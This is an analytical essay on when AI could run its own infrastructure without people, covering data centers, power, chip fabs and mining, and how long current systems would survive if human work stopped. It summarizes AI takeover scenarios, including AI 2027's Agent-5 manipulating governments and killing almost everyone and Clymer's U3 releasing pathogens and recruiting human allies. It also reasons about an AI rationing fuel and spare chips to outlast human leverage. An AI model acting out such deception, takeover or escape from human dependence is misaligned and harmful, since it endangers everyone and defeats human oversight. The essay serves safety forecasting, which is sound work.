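# When could AI run its own infrastructure? From data-center upkeep to a closed chip supply

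## What would it mean for AI to run without people, and what are the tiers?

AI models run on computer chips in large buildings called data centers. People build the data centers, replace failed parts and run the power plants that supply them. Other people make the chips, or mine and refine the minerals that chipmaking requires. If all of them stopped working, today's AI systems would stop too, though not immediately. Writers on AI risk have argued for years about whether AI could ever do without this labor. Much of the detailed writing on the question dates from 2025 and 2026 and consists mostly of essays, scenarios and economic models.

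The question matters for safety because some researchers worry that AI systems with goals opposed to ours could take control of the world, or even kill everyone. As long as those systems need people to keep them running, killing everyone would shut them down too.

No one knows how many people it takes to keep AI running today. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed tens of millions and said she would like somebody to map the whole production chain and count properly. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates what AI models can do, and Lee is a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots.

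### From quartz to the power socket

The silicon in an AI chip begins as quartzite or another natural form of silica. Smelters turn it into silicon metal, and chemical plants refine part of that metal into polysilicon, the ultra-pure grade that chips require. The US Geological Survey's *Silicon* (Schnebele, 2026) estimates that in 2025 China made almost 80% of the world's silicon materials, a category that includes alloys for steelmaking.

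High-purity quartz is used to make the crucibles that hold polysilicon while it melts. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, counted two American producers in 2025, both around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. They crush, wash and sort the rock, then put it through physical, chemical and thermal processing. At least one ships its product overseas for further processing.

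A crystal grower dips a seed crystal into molten silicon at over 1,400°C and slowly draws it up while it turns, forming a single cylindrical crystal. Saws then cut the cylinder into wafers. According to the American Ceramic Society, growers learn as apprentices to master growers and take a long time to become skilled. Each crucible used to hold the molten silicon can be used only once.

The wafers go to a fab, a factory that makes chips on them. Machines lay down a thin film of material and a light-sensitive coating, a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating, and reactive gases etch away the excess. The cycle then repeats for the next layer. Making a finished chip from a wafer takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report*. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features.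 It has more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers, so much of the human work behind a chip happens before the fab starts running.

Automated carriers already do much of the work of moving wafers inside the fab, and software schedules which machine takes them next. Taiwan's TSMC, the largest chip producer, still employed 90,557 people at the end of 2025, including 24,917 technicians and 44,690 professionals. Its headcount had grown by 8% in a year, while the number of technicians grew by only 2%. That would fit a business where machines have taken over moving wafers and people do the diagnosis and design, but TSMC does not break the figures down by task, and some of the professionals work in research rather than production.

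After the fab makes the processor, packaging plants join it to its memory, and other factories build the packaged chips into servers. Technicians bolt the servers into racks, connect the power, cooling and network cables, and return to fix what breaks. Outside the data center, other crews run the power plants and maintain the power lines.

This labor falls into four tiers: data-center upkeep, power, chip fabrication, and mining and materials processing. Some of the boundaries are a matter of convention. Companies that build fab machines, such as ASML, belong with chip fabrication, while crystal growing belongs with materials because fabs buy their wafers from outside suppliers. Robots are the most likely replacement for people in all four tiers, so they are not a tier of their own, though they also need factories and repairs.

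### Self-sufficient AI

The usual test for whether AI could run without people comes from Cotra's post *Self-sufficient AI* (January 5, 2026). She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, along with the chips, power supply, factories and robots behind them, that could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died. She proposed it because she finds the more familiar milestone, artificial general intelligence, too vague to forecast. A scenario with no people left is harder to misread than a phrase like "virtually all cognitive tasks", which people can interpret in very different ways.

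To qualify as running without people, the AIs have to stay alive and grow. Staying alive means maintaining, repairing and eventually replacing the equipment they run on. At first, this would involve only the data-center and power tiers. But chips wear out, and a population of AIs without a fab would shrink as its hardware failed, so staying alive requires all four tiers in the long run.

The AIs could grow at first through software. They might make their code more efficient, or train smaller models to imitate larger ones, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would need more chips, buildings and power. In Cotra's sketch, robots mine high-purity quartz, turn it into wafers and etch the wafers into chips. The real chain is longer, because the quartz is used to make the crucibles that hold molten silicon, and the silicon itself comes through smelters and refineries.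 To keep growing for long, the AIs would also have to find new sources of energy and raw materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare events such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra considers full self-sufficiency a late milestone. She also warns that AI could plausibly seize and hold control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks, so the danger could begin before AI is self-sufficient.

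Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as capability. Suppose an AI could run a power plant through robots, but utilities still employed people to do it. If those people died, the AI would have the skill but not the robots, and it would have to build them before the grid failed. Cotra allows that it might find an ingenious solution, but by her definition it would not have been self-sufficient on the day the people died.

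She considers this a strength of the definition because she expects the gap between capability and deployment to be short. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the industry by more than a couple of years. Lee's experience suggests the gap can be longer. Six years before their conversation, he reported on Starship, a company whose sidewalk robots deliver lunch, and wrote that the robots seemed about to be everywhere. They worked, and the company has grown a lot since, but they are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that some mixture of reliability problems, human maintenance and thin margins explains why. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed a related obstacle. Narayanan has stressed that machines such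 as self-driving cars must encounter failures in real conditions before they can learn from them, and people may not want to be nearby when that happens.

Lunch delivery may be a poor guide to chipmaking, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply and would pay well for anything that raised output. Lee grants that more fabs would be profitable, but he is less sure that their number is limited by manual labor rather than by unwritten expertise. This disagreement explains much of why Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

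### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three thresholds a sector crosses as it moves from human to machine labor, using farming to explain them. If nobody could do any farm work tomorrow, tractors and harvesters would sit idle and output would fall by 100%. If the machines vanished instead and people farmed like medieval peasants, output would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

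Call a sector's present output *Y*, its output with machines alone *M*, and its output with people alone *P*. Cotra's thresholds then come out as follows:

- **Adequacy:** *M* > 0. Machines alone produce something.
- **Parity:** *M* > *P*. Losing the machines hurts more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** *M* > *Y*. Removing the people raises output.

In farming today, *M* is zero and *P* is less than a tenth of *Y*, so farming has not reached even adequacy. Chess has reached supremacy, because adding a human partner to a chess computer raises the cost without improving the play.

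Adequacy is a very low bar. A fab that made one working chip for every thousand it makes now, with nobody in the building, would meet it. Parity can also be a low bar, because it compares what machines can do alone with what people can do alone, not with present output. If farm robots alone could produce 12% of today's harvest and people alone 8%, farming would be at parity, but losing the people would still cut the harvest by 88%.

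How much adequacy helps an AI population depends on how fast its hardware wears out. Suppose the population runs on a million chips that last five years on average. Replacing them takes 200,000 new chips a year. An adequate fab that made only 50,000 a year could support 250,000 chips in the long run, so the population would shrink by three-quarters. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any hardware that wears out, including the robots.

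Four tiers that each pass the thresholds separately could still fail them together, because each may depend on people working elsewhere. In the farming example, people vanish only from farms, so diesel and spare parts keep arriving, but self-sufficiency would remove people from everywhere at once. A fab could be adequate on its own while still buying wafers, gases and replacement parts from companies that employ people.

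People would also be unlikely to notice when AI reached adequacy. Cotra makes this point about AI research, where no company would hand the work over to AIs that could barely do it. It applies at least as well to fabs, whose owners have no reason to remove all their workers and let output collapse.

### Operating, repairing and building

A power plant that runs unattended overnight has automated its operation, but workers may still have to repair it when a pump fails, and people had to build it. Claims about automation often conflate operation, repair and construction, and every tier includes all three.

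| Tier | Operating | Repairing | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center upkeep | Watching servers, cooling and networks | Swapping failed parts, tracing bad cables | Putting up new halls and filling them with servers |
| Power | Running plants and balancing the grid | Mending turbines, transformers and lines | New plants and new lines |
| Chip fabrication | Moving wafers through hundreds of steps | Servicing lithography and other machines | New fabs and the machines inside them |
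| Mining and materials | Digging, crushing, refining, growing crystals | Fixing crushers and furnaces, recovering from storms | New mines and refineries |

TSMC is operating and building fabs at its Arizona site at the same time. The first fab began volume production at the end of 2024, the second is built and being equipped, and work on a third began in 2025. Chips from a new production line reach shops more than a year after a lithography machine arrives, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

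Repair is the easiest of the three to overlook because people don't notice it when it goes well. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* describes support engineers who use AI in the field to diagnose machines and plan preventive maintenance. The AI makes their visits more efficient, but engineers still make them. In the materials tier, Hurricane Helene stopped production at Spruce Pine in 2024. Sibelco, which mines quartz there, credited its employees when it restarted operations. A robot that could run the mine under normal conditions might be unable to help restore it after a hurricane.

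### Survival time and human leverage

Survival time is how long a system keeps working after a given human input stops, and it varies by input. According to the American Ceramic Society's article, 70–90% of the world's crucible-grade quartz comes from Spruce Pine, and advanced chip production would halt within months if shipments stopped. The article gives no figures for stockpiles, and Goodin lists other producing countries, so "months" is a rough guess. Chips already in data centers would keep running even if production halted.

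Human leverage is the ability of people to constrain AI by withholding work or supplies it needs. It doesn't include force, such as bombing a data center, which would remain possible even if AI needed nothing from anyone. The idea has an older political form. *Liberty by Design*, a work on automation and tyranny, argues that companies, governments and armies all fail if enough people walk out, and that automation removes this check. With AI, survival time determines how soon a walkout would have an effect. If the machines could run for years without new chips, a strike at the fabs would put little pressure on them in the first month, and they could use the time to learn the strikers' jobs.

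The four tiers are a tool for analysis, and AI need not cross them in order. One country might automate its mines while its data centers still employed technicians, and a new technology might make a whole tier unnecessary. The tiers also depend on one another. TSMC alone uses nearly 10% of Taiwan's electricity, Focus Taiwan reported, so a fab without workers would be idle within hours if power stations lost their workers and shut down. Cotra's forecast groups the tiers together as "AI production", which covers chips, fabs, fab equipment, power plants and everything else that AI runs on, and puts it after AI research.

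## In what order do published forecasts and scenarios place the tiers?

Forecasters usually discuss the physical side of AI while addressing another question, such as how fast the economy could grow or how an AI might seize power. Few treat the four tiers separately, so readers have to infer the order from details such as who builds the factories, where the ore comes from, and when human workers are no longer needed. The best-known works agree that AI will automate thinking before physical work, and in several, people do the physical work under AI instruction until there are enough robots. They give much less detail on which tier AI could run without people first.

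*AI 2027* has the most detailed storyline. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two co-authors published it in 2025 as their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and has two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI that shows signs of working against it, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Kokotajlo and his co-authors built the story around the year they thought most likely, but their median forecasts were later, so the order of events is a better guide to their views than the dates.

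### Cognitive work first

Cotra's post in Planned Obsolescence applies her three thresholds (adequacy, parity and supremacy) to AI research and then to AI production. She places all three research milestones first. She thinks AI is already close to adequacy in research and expects the other two to follow within a few years. The resulting AIs, she writes, could probably learn new skills, including running robots, mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking, from far less data than today's systems need. She writes that reaching the production milestones would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

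Her order depends on research being easier to automate than production. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, gives reasons to think it is. Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for very fast growth in physical output once robot factories can build more robot factories. It argues that cognitive tasks, especially in AI research, cover a narrower range than physical ones. Cognitive tasks also leave records that AI can learn from, such as documents and meeting notes, whereas collecting data on physical work is expensive. They also happen entirely on computers, which avoids the complications of the real world.

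Forethought also expects physical automation to spread more slowly once it starts. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful model at once after training it, but would need years to build millions of humanoid robots after perfecting one. Complex factories also take longer to build than AI systems take to train. Forethought calls the note rough and says it is less confident than usual in the conclusions, though this part of the argument seems fairly safe.

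It is less clear how the argument applies to the tiers. A fab employs process engineers as well as people who service machines, and much of what the engineers know is unwritten. Their work is cognitive, but it doesn't leave the kind of record that Forethought has in mind. Power plants and mines have planners and schedulers too, so every tier includes both cognitive and physical work. "Cognitive before physical" therefore suggests that AI will take over diagnosis and planning in all four tiers before it takes over repairs, but it doesn't show which tier would come first.

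*AI 2027* follows the same pattern. During 2027, OpenBrain's AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything, but the physical economy doesn't change until 2028.

### AI-directed people, then robots

By mid-2028 in the race ending, an AI called Agent-5 is far beyond the best human experts in every field, but it still needs people to build things. It persuades the American military that China is developing terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI acts as central planner and the government waives red tape. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building factories.

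Some of the new factories make consumer goods or weapons, but most of the capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month.

Kokotajlo described this stage more fully in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. A company with superintelligent AI would at first pay millions of people to work in its zones, including people who know nothing about construction. The AI would watch through their phones and tell them which part goes where. Kokotajlo calls these workers "moist robots". The company would also buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them to make robots, since cars and robots probably use similar parts and materials. He expects AI to learn to control robots extremely quickly, and thinks building enough robots will be more of a bottleneck.

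In Forethought's version, AI-directed human labor is the first of three phases. It comes first because it requires better AI but no better robots. Workers could wear cameras and microphones, and AI could give each of them advice in real time, reorganize whole factories and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates that physical output might rise about tenfold:

- More productive workers would roughly double it.
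- Better-run organizations would triple it.
- An influx of former office workers into manual jobs would double it again.

The three factors multiply to twelve, and Forethought rounds down. The tripling is based on the finding that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so it assumes that AI could make the average firm as productive as the top ones. That may be optimistic for industries where the best firms have better sites or newer equipment as well as better managers.

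The first phase ends because people can only work so efficiently. In the second, robots gradually replace them, and people keep only the jobs where they have a strong advantage, until no such jobs remain. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, because most equipment today is designed for human workers. Later machines could take whatever form suited the job. Forethought expects a whole array of factories to copy itself collectively, with each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than any single robot copying itself.

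The third phase is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Forethought puts it last because smaller things are faster to build, so engineers would keep shrinking their machines once the larger ones had reached their physical limits. But Forethought also says AI might develop nanotechnology quickly, without an industrial explosion first, in which case the second phase might hardly happen.

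Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* also puts human labor before robots, but under much worse conditions. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, imagines an AI called U3 that releases engineered pathogens while people still outnumber robots by about a million to one. It has prepared hidden bases with batteries, AI hardware, excavators, concrete mixers and manufacturing machines. To staff them, it recruits members of criminal groups and cults, whom it has vaccinated or supplied with hazmat suits. They begin with production lines for simple things such as radios, cameras and vaccines. By 2029 U3 is building nuclear power plants. By 2031 robots outnumber human laborers, and U3 no longer needs its human allies.

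Clymer presents this scenario as his worst nightmare and says it is not a prediction. Its dates have already proved wrong, since it has the pathogens appearing in June 2026. The order of events is still useful because it separates takeover from self-sufficiency. U3 attacks about five years before it can do without people, and it keeps some of them alive to get through those years.

The story is vague about how the gap closes. Robots could outnumber laborers long before the laborers became unnecessary. If only a few thousand people could keep a chip plant running, they would still be needed however many robots were pouring concrete elsewhere.

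### Where the ore, the power and the chips come from

The robot economy in *AI 2027* starts without its own mines or power plants, and needs its own raw materials and energy only once it has grown as large as the human economy. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors explain in the footnotes that it would at first depend on shipments from the human economy, including materials from human mines, and would have plenty of existing equipment to take apart. They expect that by the time it outgrew those mines, millions of superintelligent AIs would have found new deposits and better ways to exploit them, such as robots that strip-mine the seabed. The factories would already have built mining robots and solar panels in preparation.

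Mining comes late in this scenario because the zones can buy ore from people as long as people have enough to sell. It would come late even if mines were easy to automate. The same is true of energy. The order reflects when the robot economy needs to run each tier itself, so it is poor evidence about which tier is hardest to automate.

In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo similarly lists mining robots with factory robots, construction robots and autonomous vehicles as parts of one package for building more factories, and adds ore-processing equipment. He doesn't seem to regard mining as a separate problem that AI would have to solve later.

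By late 2029 in the race ending, only a few niche industries still trade with the robot economy. A footnote gives the example of people who find old, unused equipment and sell it for scrap. In early 2030 the robots, having filled their zones and large parts of the ocean, expand into areas that people had kept for themselves and cover prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. About three months later the AI kills almost everyone. The story gives no date for when the robot economy could first have survived without people, but it presumably falls between the end of 2028, when the zones still gain a lot from trade, and the middle of 2030.

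Chip fabrication has no step of its own in these years, although the plot depends on a great many chips. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor that comes with its own hardware, and the replacement covers every American chip that had been running Agent-5. There is no account of whether people or robots worked in the fabs that made the new hardware. Data-center upkeep is missing too. Agent-5 offers to optimize power plants and data centers in late 2027, but that is planning work, and the later chapters don't cover who replaces failed servers.

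Clymer's story has a similar gap. It roughly dates the power tier, since the nuclear plants are under construction by 2029, but its account of the rebuilding includes no mine or fab. U3 begins with a stock of AI hardware. Either that hardware lasts until the robots can replace it, or the recruits learn to make chips after the world economy has collapsed. The second would be very hard, because a modern fab depends on so many suppliers.

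One post on the forum LessWrong, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, does name a hardest tier. In its scenario, neither nanotechnology nor vastly superhuman AI is possible. An AI gains control of one country through human puppets, builds a large robotic infrastructure there, and then attacks everyone else. Robots build more robots, including humanoid ones that operate machinery made for people. "Chips fabs are the main difficulty," the author writes, and the whole effort "may take around 1 year".

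Neither claim comes with an argument. The year looks especially doubtful, because the same passage requires the infrastructure to grow to a size comparable to the world economy. The post is more careful about electricity. It points out that AI needs a constant supply and people do not, so an AI that hadn't replaced everyone would be vulnerable to attacks on the grid. It also predicts that the AI would build underground for secrecy, which would rule out solar power, but it doesn't name another source.

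| Work | Order of events | Tiers it mentions | What it skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | AI research; factories built by AI-directed people; robots; own energy and raw materials | Power; mining and materials | How fabs and data-center upkeep stop needing people |
| Forethought | Cognitive work; AI-directed people; robot factories; nanotechnology | None as a separate step | Any order among the tiers |
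| Planned Obsolescence | AI research; AI production | All four, as one block | Any order inside the block |
| Clymer | AI research; takeover; recruited people; nuclear plants; robots outnumber laborers | Power | Mines, fabs and data-center upkeep |
| *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* | Control of one country; robots that build robots; attack on the rest | Chip fabrication; power | Mining and data-center upkeep |

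The forecasters in the table put cognitive automation first and then treat physical automation more or less as one event. The LessWrong post is a partial exception because it has no stage in which AI automates research. Only Cotra covers all four tiers, and she puts them in a single category.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the writers did not work independently. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Larsen for conversations that inspired his story. *AI 2027* refers readers to Forethought's account of the industrial explosion, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors "basically agree with". All of them derived the order from general expectations about AI and robots, not from studying and comparing fabs, mines and power plants.

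### One block or four steps?

There is a serious argument that the tiers would arrive together. Suppose today's robots mainly lack a mind that can learn any manual job as quickly as a person can. Once AI companies built one, they could use it everywhere. A robot that had learned to replace a server's power supply could learn to service a pump, and after that a furnace. Cotra's expectation that future AIs will need much less data supports this view, as does Kokotajlo's claim that superintelligent AI would be at least as data-efficient as people. In Clymer's story, the main bottleneck to robotics is "brains not limbs", and even flimsy robots become useful when better software controls them.

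On this view, the number of robots would determine the gaps between tiers. While robots were scarce, whoever controlled them would have to choose where to send them first. Forethought suggests that early autonomous robots might specialize in making more robots, because that would be the most valuable job. So even if the argument for a block is right, the tiers could arrive in an order set by these priorities. Data centers might keep their human technicians for years after robots could have replaced them, because the robots would be more useful in a robot factory.

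The argument for a real sequence starts from the differences between the tiers. A data center holds thousands of similar servers in similar racks, indoors, on level floors. A fab is also indoors, but its machines are far more varied. Power lines run long distances outdoors in all weather. Mines have to cope with varying ground conditions and sometimes with extreme weather, such as the hurricane that hit Spruce Pine.

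Forethought expects AI to automate cognitive work first. It argues that automation will come sooner when tasks are less varied, when there is more data about them, and when fewer things can go wrong in the physical world. By those standards, data-center upkeep is a plausible first tier. The jobs are fairly repetitive, the setting is controlled, and AI companies have easy access to the buildings, so they could record technicians at work. The other three tiers are harder to rank. Robots could move around more easily in a fab, which is clean and predictable, but the work there is extremely varied and depends heavily on unwritten expertise. A mine may involve fewer kinds of work, but the conditions are much worse.

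The tiers could also be reached at different times because suppliers are in different countries. ASML is in the Netherlands and TSMC is in Taiwan, so an American company that had automated its own data centers would still depend on workers abroad. *AI 2027* addresses this with new zones around the world in 2029, which still need permission from human governments.

*Android Dreams*, a robotics scenario from November 2025, describes a slower, more piecemeal path. A fictional company called Waytek sells robots for a few narrow jobs, such as folding laundry in industrial laundromats, folding hotel towels and basic food processing. As its AI improves at each job over months, the robots go from 80% of human speed to 90% and then 95%. Companies like Waytek expand over five years. Human workers still have to step in when robots get stuck or break down, and fitting the robots into a messy workplace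 is difficult every time. If robots had to enter chipmaking and mining one job at a time, the tiers could be many years apart.

In *AI 2027*, even the superintelligent Agent-5 has only a few months of real-world experience in most professions by mid-2028, so some people are still better than it is at niche skills. *AI 2027* predicts that this period will be short because Agent-5 has read every book and learns faster than people do. Whether that is enough depends on how much of these skills is in books and how much is tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that Cotra and Lee disagree about.

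Treating the tiers as a block also hides information, even for someone who accepts Cotra's forecast. Let *D*, *P*, *F* and *M* be the years in which machines alone could first handle data-center upkeep, power, chip fabrication, and mining and materials. If making and running AI requires all four, then the year *T* in which AI production as a whole reaches adequacy satisfies

*T* ≥ max(*D*, *P*, *F*, *M*).

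*T* can be later than the dates for all four tiers because the tiers depend on one another. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI can run data-center upkeep from 2030, power from 2033, mining from 2035 and fabs from 2041. A forecast for the block would correctly give 2041 at the earliest, but it would give the same date if AI became able to run all four tiers only in 2041. People would have much more warning if the dates were staggered.

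The gap between the tiers' dates depends mostly on how well skills carry over from one tier to another. If a robot with a year's experience in data centers could be useful in a refinery within days, treating the tiers as a single block would be a good approximation. If it needed months of new training for each job, as Waytek's robots do, the tiers would probably be automated one at a time.

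## How long would today's AI systems last if people stopped working?

If everyone stopped working without warning, most data centers would probably shut down within days, while nearly all of their chips still worked. The chips could last for years, but they need power, cooling and network connections, which would fail much sooner. Nobody has tested this, so any estimate has to combine failure records from fully staffed systems with engineers' guesses about how those systems would run without staff.

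### The grid

A power grid has to match supply to demand continuously and keep its voltage within limits. Automatic controls do most of that work, and operators step in when something unusual happens. On August 14, 2003, part of Ohio's grid came close to running without alert operators. Alarm software at FirstEnergy, a local utility, failed at 14:14, and the operators didn't begin to suspect it for more than 90 minutes, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) by NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America. High-voltage lines started failing at 15:05. A much wider cascade of failures began just before 16:06, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). It blacked out an area with about 50 million people, and parts of the United States had no power for four days.

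The grid collapsed less than two hours after its operators lost their alarms. Several power plants in the region were also out of service that day, so an unwatched grid might last longer when more plants are running.

Sometimes a grid fails too fast for operators to help. On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost all their power in a cascade that took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, blamed a combination of factors that made voltage rise quickly and generators disconnect one after another. People restored power within 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, and without them the blackout might have been permanent.

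The most detailed guesses about individual power plants come from *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails*, an engineer's answer to a reader's question. The engineer, SDStaff Una, wrote that coal plants need someone to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours, and that many would shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas pipelines might hold their pressure for one to three days. Nuclear plants could run for a few days to a week, and hydroelectric plants for days or weeks. The grid would fail sooner than most of its plants would on their own, because failures spread. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours.

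Una was writing when coal supplied about half of American electricity, and it supplies much less now. But National Geographic also predicted, in *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013), that fossil-fuel plants would shut down within a day. Plants break down fairly often even with people to fix them. Utility Dive reports that the forced outage rate, the share of conventional generation unavailable because of breakdowns, reached 9.2% in 2025.

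Fuel deliveries would stop at once, except for fuel already in the pipelines. The closest research is on pandemics. *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015) cites an estimate that refineries would have to shut down after losing 30% of their staff. In *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2026) warn that mass labor shortages could cause vital sectors to collapse. They focus on food and water for people, but data centers depend on the same grid and fuel trucks.

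### Batteries and diesel

When the grid fails, a data center switches to batteries, which only have to last until the generators start. Designers have traditionally allowed 15 to 30 minutes of battery power, according to Agee's *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center*. The Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) notes that most operators then rely on diesel generators. The institute's certification standard requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, Mission Critical reported. Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) gives a figure of up to 48 hours.

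An AI in control of the building could make the fuel last longer by turning off most of the servers. If fuel use fell in proportion to the load, a 48-hour supply could last eight days at a quarter of the site's normal power. The real gain would be smaller, because diesel engines are less efficient at low loads.

More fuel would help only up to a point. According to the generator maker Cummins, the international standard limits standby generators to 200 running hours a year, or a little over eight days. A generator might keep running past that limit, but it isn't designed to run for months. National Geographic estimated that most backup generators would last only a day or two with nobody to check the oil and refill the tanks. That estimate was for places like hospitals and military bases, and a data center's generators may be better maintained.

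### Chips and servers

Most AI systems run on graphics processors, or GPUs, often eight to a server. The most quoted failure rate comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024. GPU and memory faults interrupted training 220 times in 54 days, which Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* converted to an annual failure rate of about 9%.

Meta's newer figures are better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs' processors and main memory caused 30% of them. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is about three such faults per 100 GPUs per year. Engineers achieved part of the improvement by fixing particular faults and taking malfunctioning GPUs out of service.

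Many of these interruptions don't permanently disable a chip. *Leto* (2026) cites one study in which jobs could restart on the same hardware after 22.7% of failures in large training jobs at ByteDance, and another, of 256 GPUs, in which they could do so after 73% of failures. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, which had 17 failures in 55 days. Ten of those came with error codes for which the standard remedy is a restart, a reset or a reboot, all of which software could do without anyone touching the machine.

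But someone or something has to notice the problem. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a system at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. One memory error there lasted 17 days because there was no monitoring to prompt a reset. At Meta, 37 interruptions involving corrupted numbers came from seven servers, and engineers took hours to days to find the causes.

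Other operators have had much higher failure rates. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failures of 2–5% a month, many of which the vendor had to repair. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster whose engineers cut its daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. So even the low rates are partly the result of human upkeep.

Training also makes hardware look more fragile than it would be for an AI that only had to keep running. Training usually requires every GPU to work at the same time, so one failure stops them all. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100,000 GPUs whose network links each last five years on average. With 100,000 links, one fails about every 26 minutes. Counting all types of failure, Salpekar and colleagues estimate one every 18 minutes at that scale, with up to 10 of those minutes lost to recovery. They raised productive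 time from 44% to 80% by letting the rest of the cluster continue while the affected part restarted. A model that has finished training may need only one or a few servers, and a failure elsewhere wouldn't affect it.

### How fast the chips would run out

If a constant share *f* of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−*ft*).

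Half are left when *t* = ln 2 / *f*. At 9% a year, that takes about 7.7 years.

The best case in the table below comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Goedecke uses it in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* to argue against an anonymous Google architect's estimate that heavily used GPUs last three years at most. In Titan's best-cooled cage, more than 90% of the GPUs closest to the cold air were still working after six years, which implies a failure rate of at most 1.8% a year. Just over 60% of the GPUs at the top of the same cage lasted that long, which implies a failure rate of about 8.5% a year. Better cooling may explain this almost fivefold difference.

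| Annual failure rate | Source of the rate | Half left after | A tenth left after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | Titan's best-cooled GPUs | 39 years | 128 years |
| 3.2% | Meta's 2026 figures | 22 years | 72 years |
| 9% | Llama 3, 2024 | 7.7 years | 26 years |
| 24–60% | IBM's 2–5% a month, with no repairs | 1.2–2.9 years | 4–10 years |

The longest times are only calculations, since no AI chip is nearly that old. The oldest working chips Goedecke mentions are eight-year-old Google ones.

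An AI that didn't need all its chips could last longer. If chips failed at 9% a year, an AI that started with 20% more than it needed would run short after two years. One that needed only a tenth of its chips would have enough for 26 years, even if it ran them all. It could last longer still by keeping the other nine-tenths switched off and turning them on as the working ones failed. The spare chips would already be in their racks, so the AI wouldn't need robots to install them. If chips didn't age at all while off, and each working chip still failed at 9% a year, the reserve would last (9/10) ÷ (0.09 × 1/10) = 100 years. The real figure would be lower because power supplies and other parts deteriorate even when idle.

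A constant failure rate is also a simplification. *AIReSim* (2026), which describes a simulator for working out how many spare servers a cluster needs, cites findings that systematic failures are far more common than random ones. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. If a few bad machines cause most of the failures, the rest will last longer than the formula predicts. Wear has the opposite effect, because machines fail more often as they age.

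### One pump, thousands of chips

Parts that many chips share can fail and take down a whole system while the chips still work. Delta had eight system-wide outages during the study by Cui and colleagues, none caused by a GPU error. Networks caused three, the file system caused two, two were for maintenance, and one happened when a tornado disturbed the power supply.

Cooling caused only 0.3% of the interruptions in Meta's training job, but Meta had people maintaining the pumps and chillers. If coolant stopped flowing through a densely packed rack, the chips would probably overheat within minutes and shut down.

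Data centers guard against this with backups, which work well largely because someone repairs the first failure before the second one happens. In an invented example, either of two pumps can cool a hall of 10,000 GPUs, and each pump fails independently, on average once every five years. If a technician fixes a broken pump within about a day, both will be out of action at the same time only once in roughly 4,600 years. If nobody fixes anything, both pumps will have failed after 7.5 years on average. With *f* at 9%, about 5,100 of the GPUs would still work when the hall lost its cooling at that point.

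Network switches follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's finding that 0.051% of the switches that connect a rack of servers have a critical error or crash each month. At that rate, a site with 2,000 such switches would have about one failure a month. Alibaba gives its servers a second switch as a backup, but without repairs the backups would gradually fail too.

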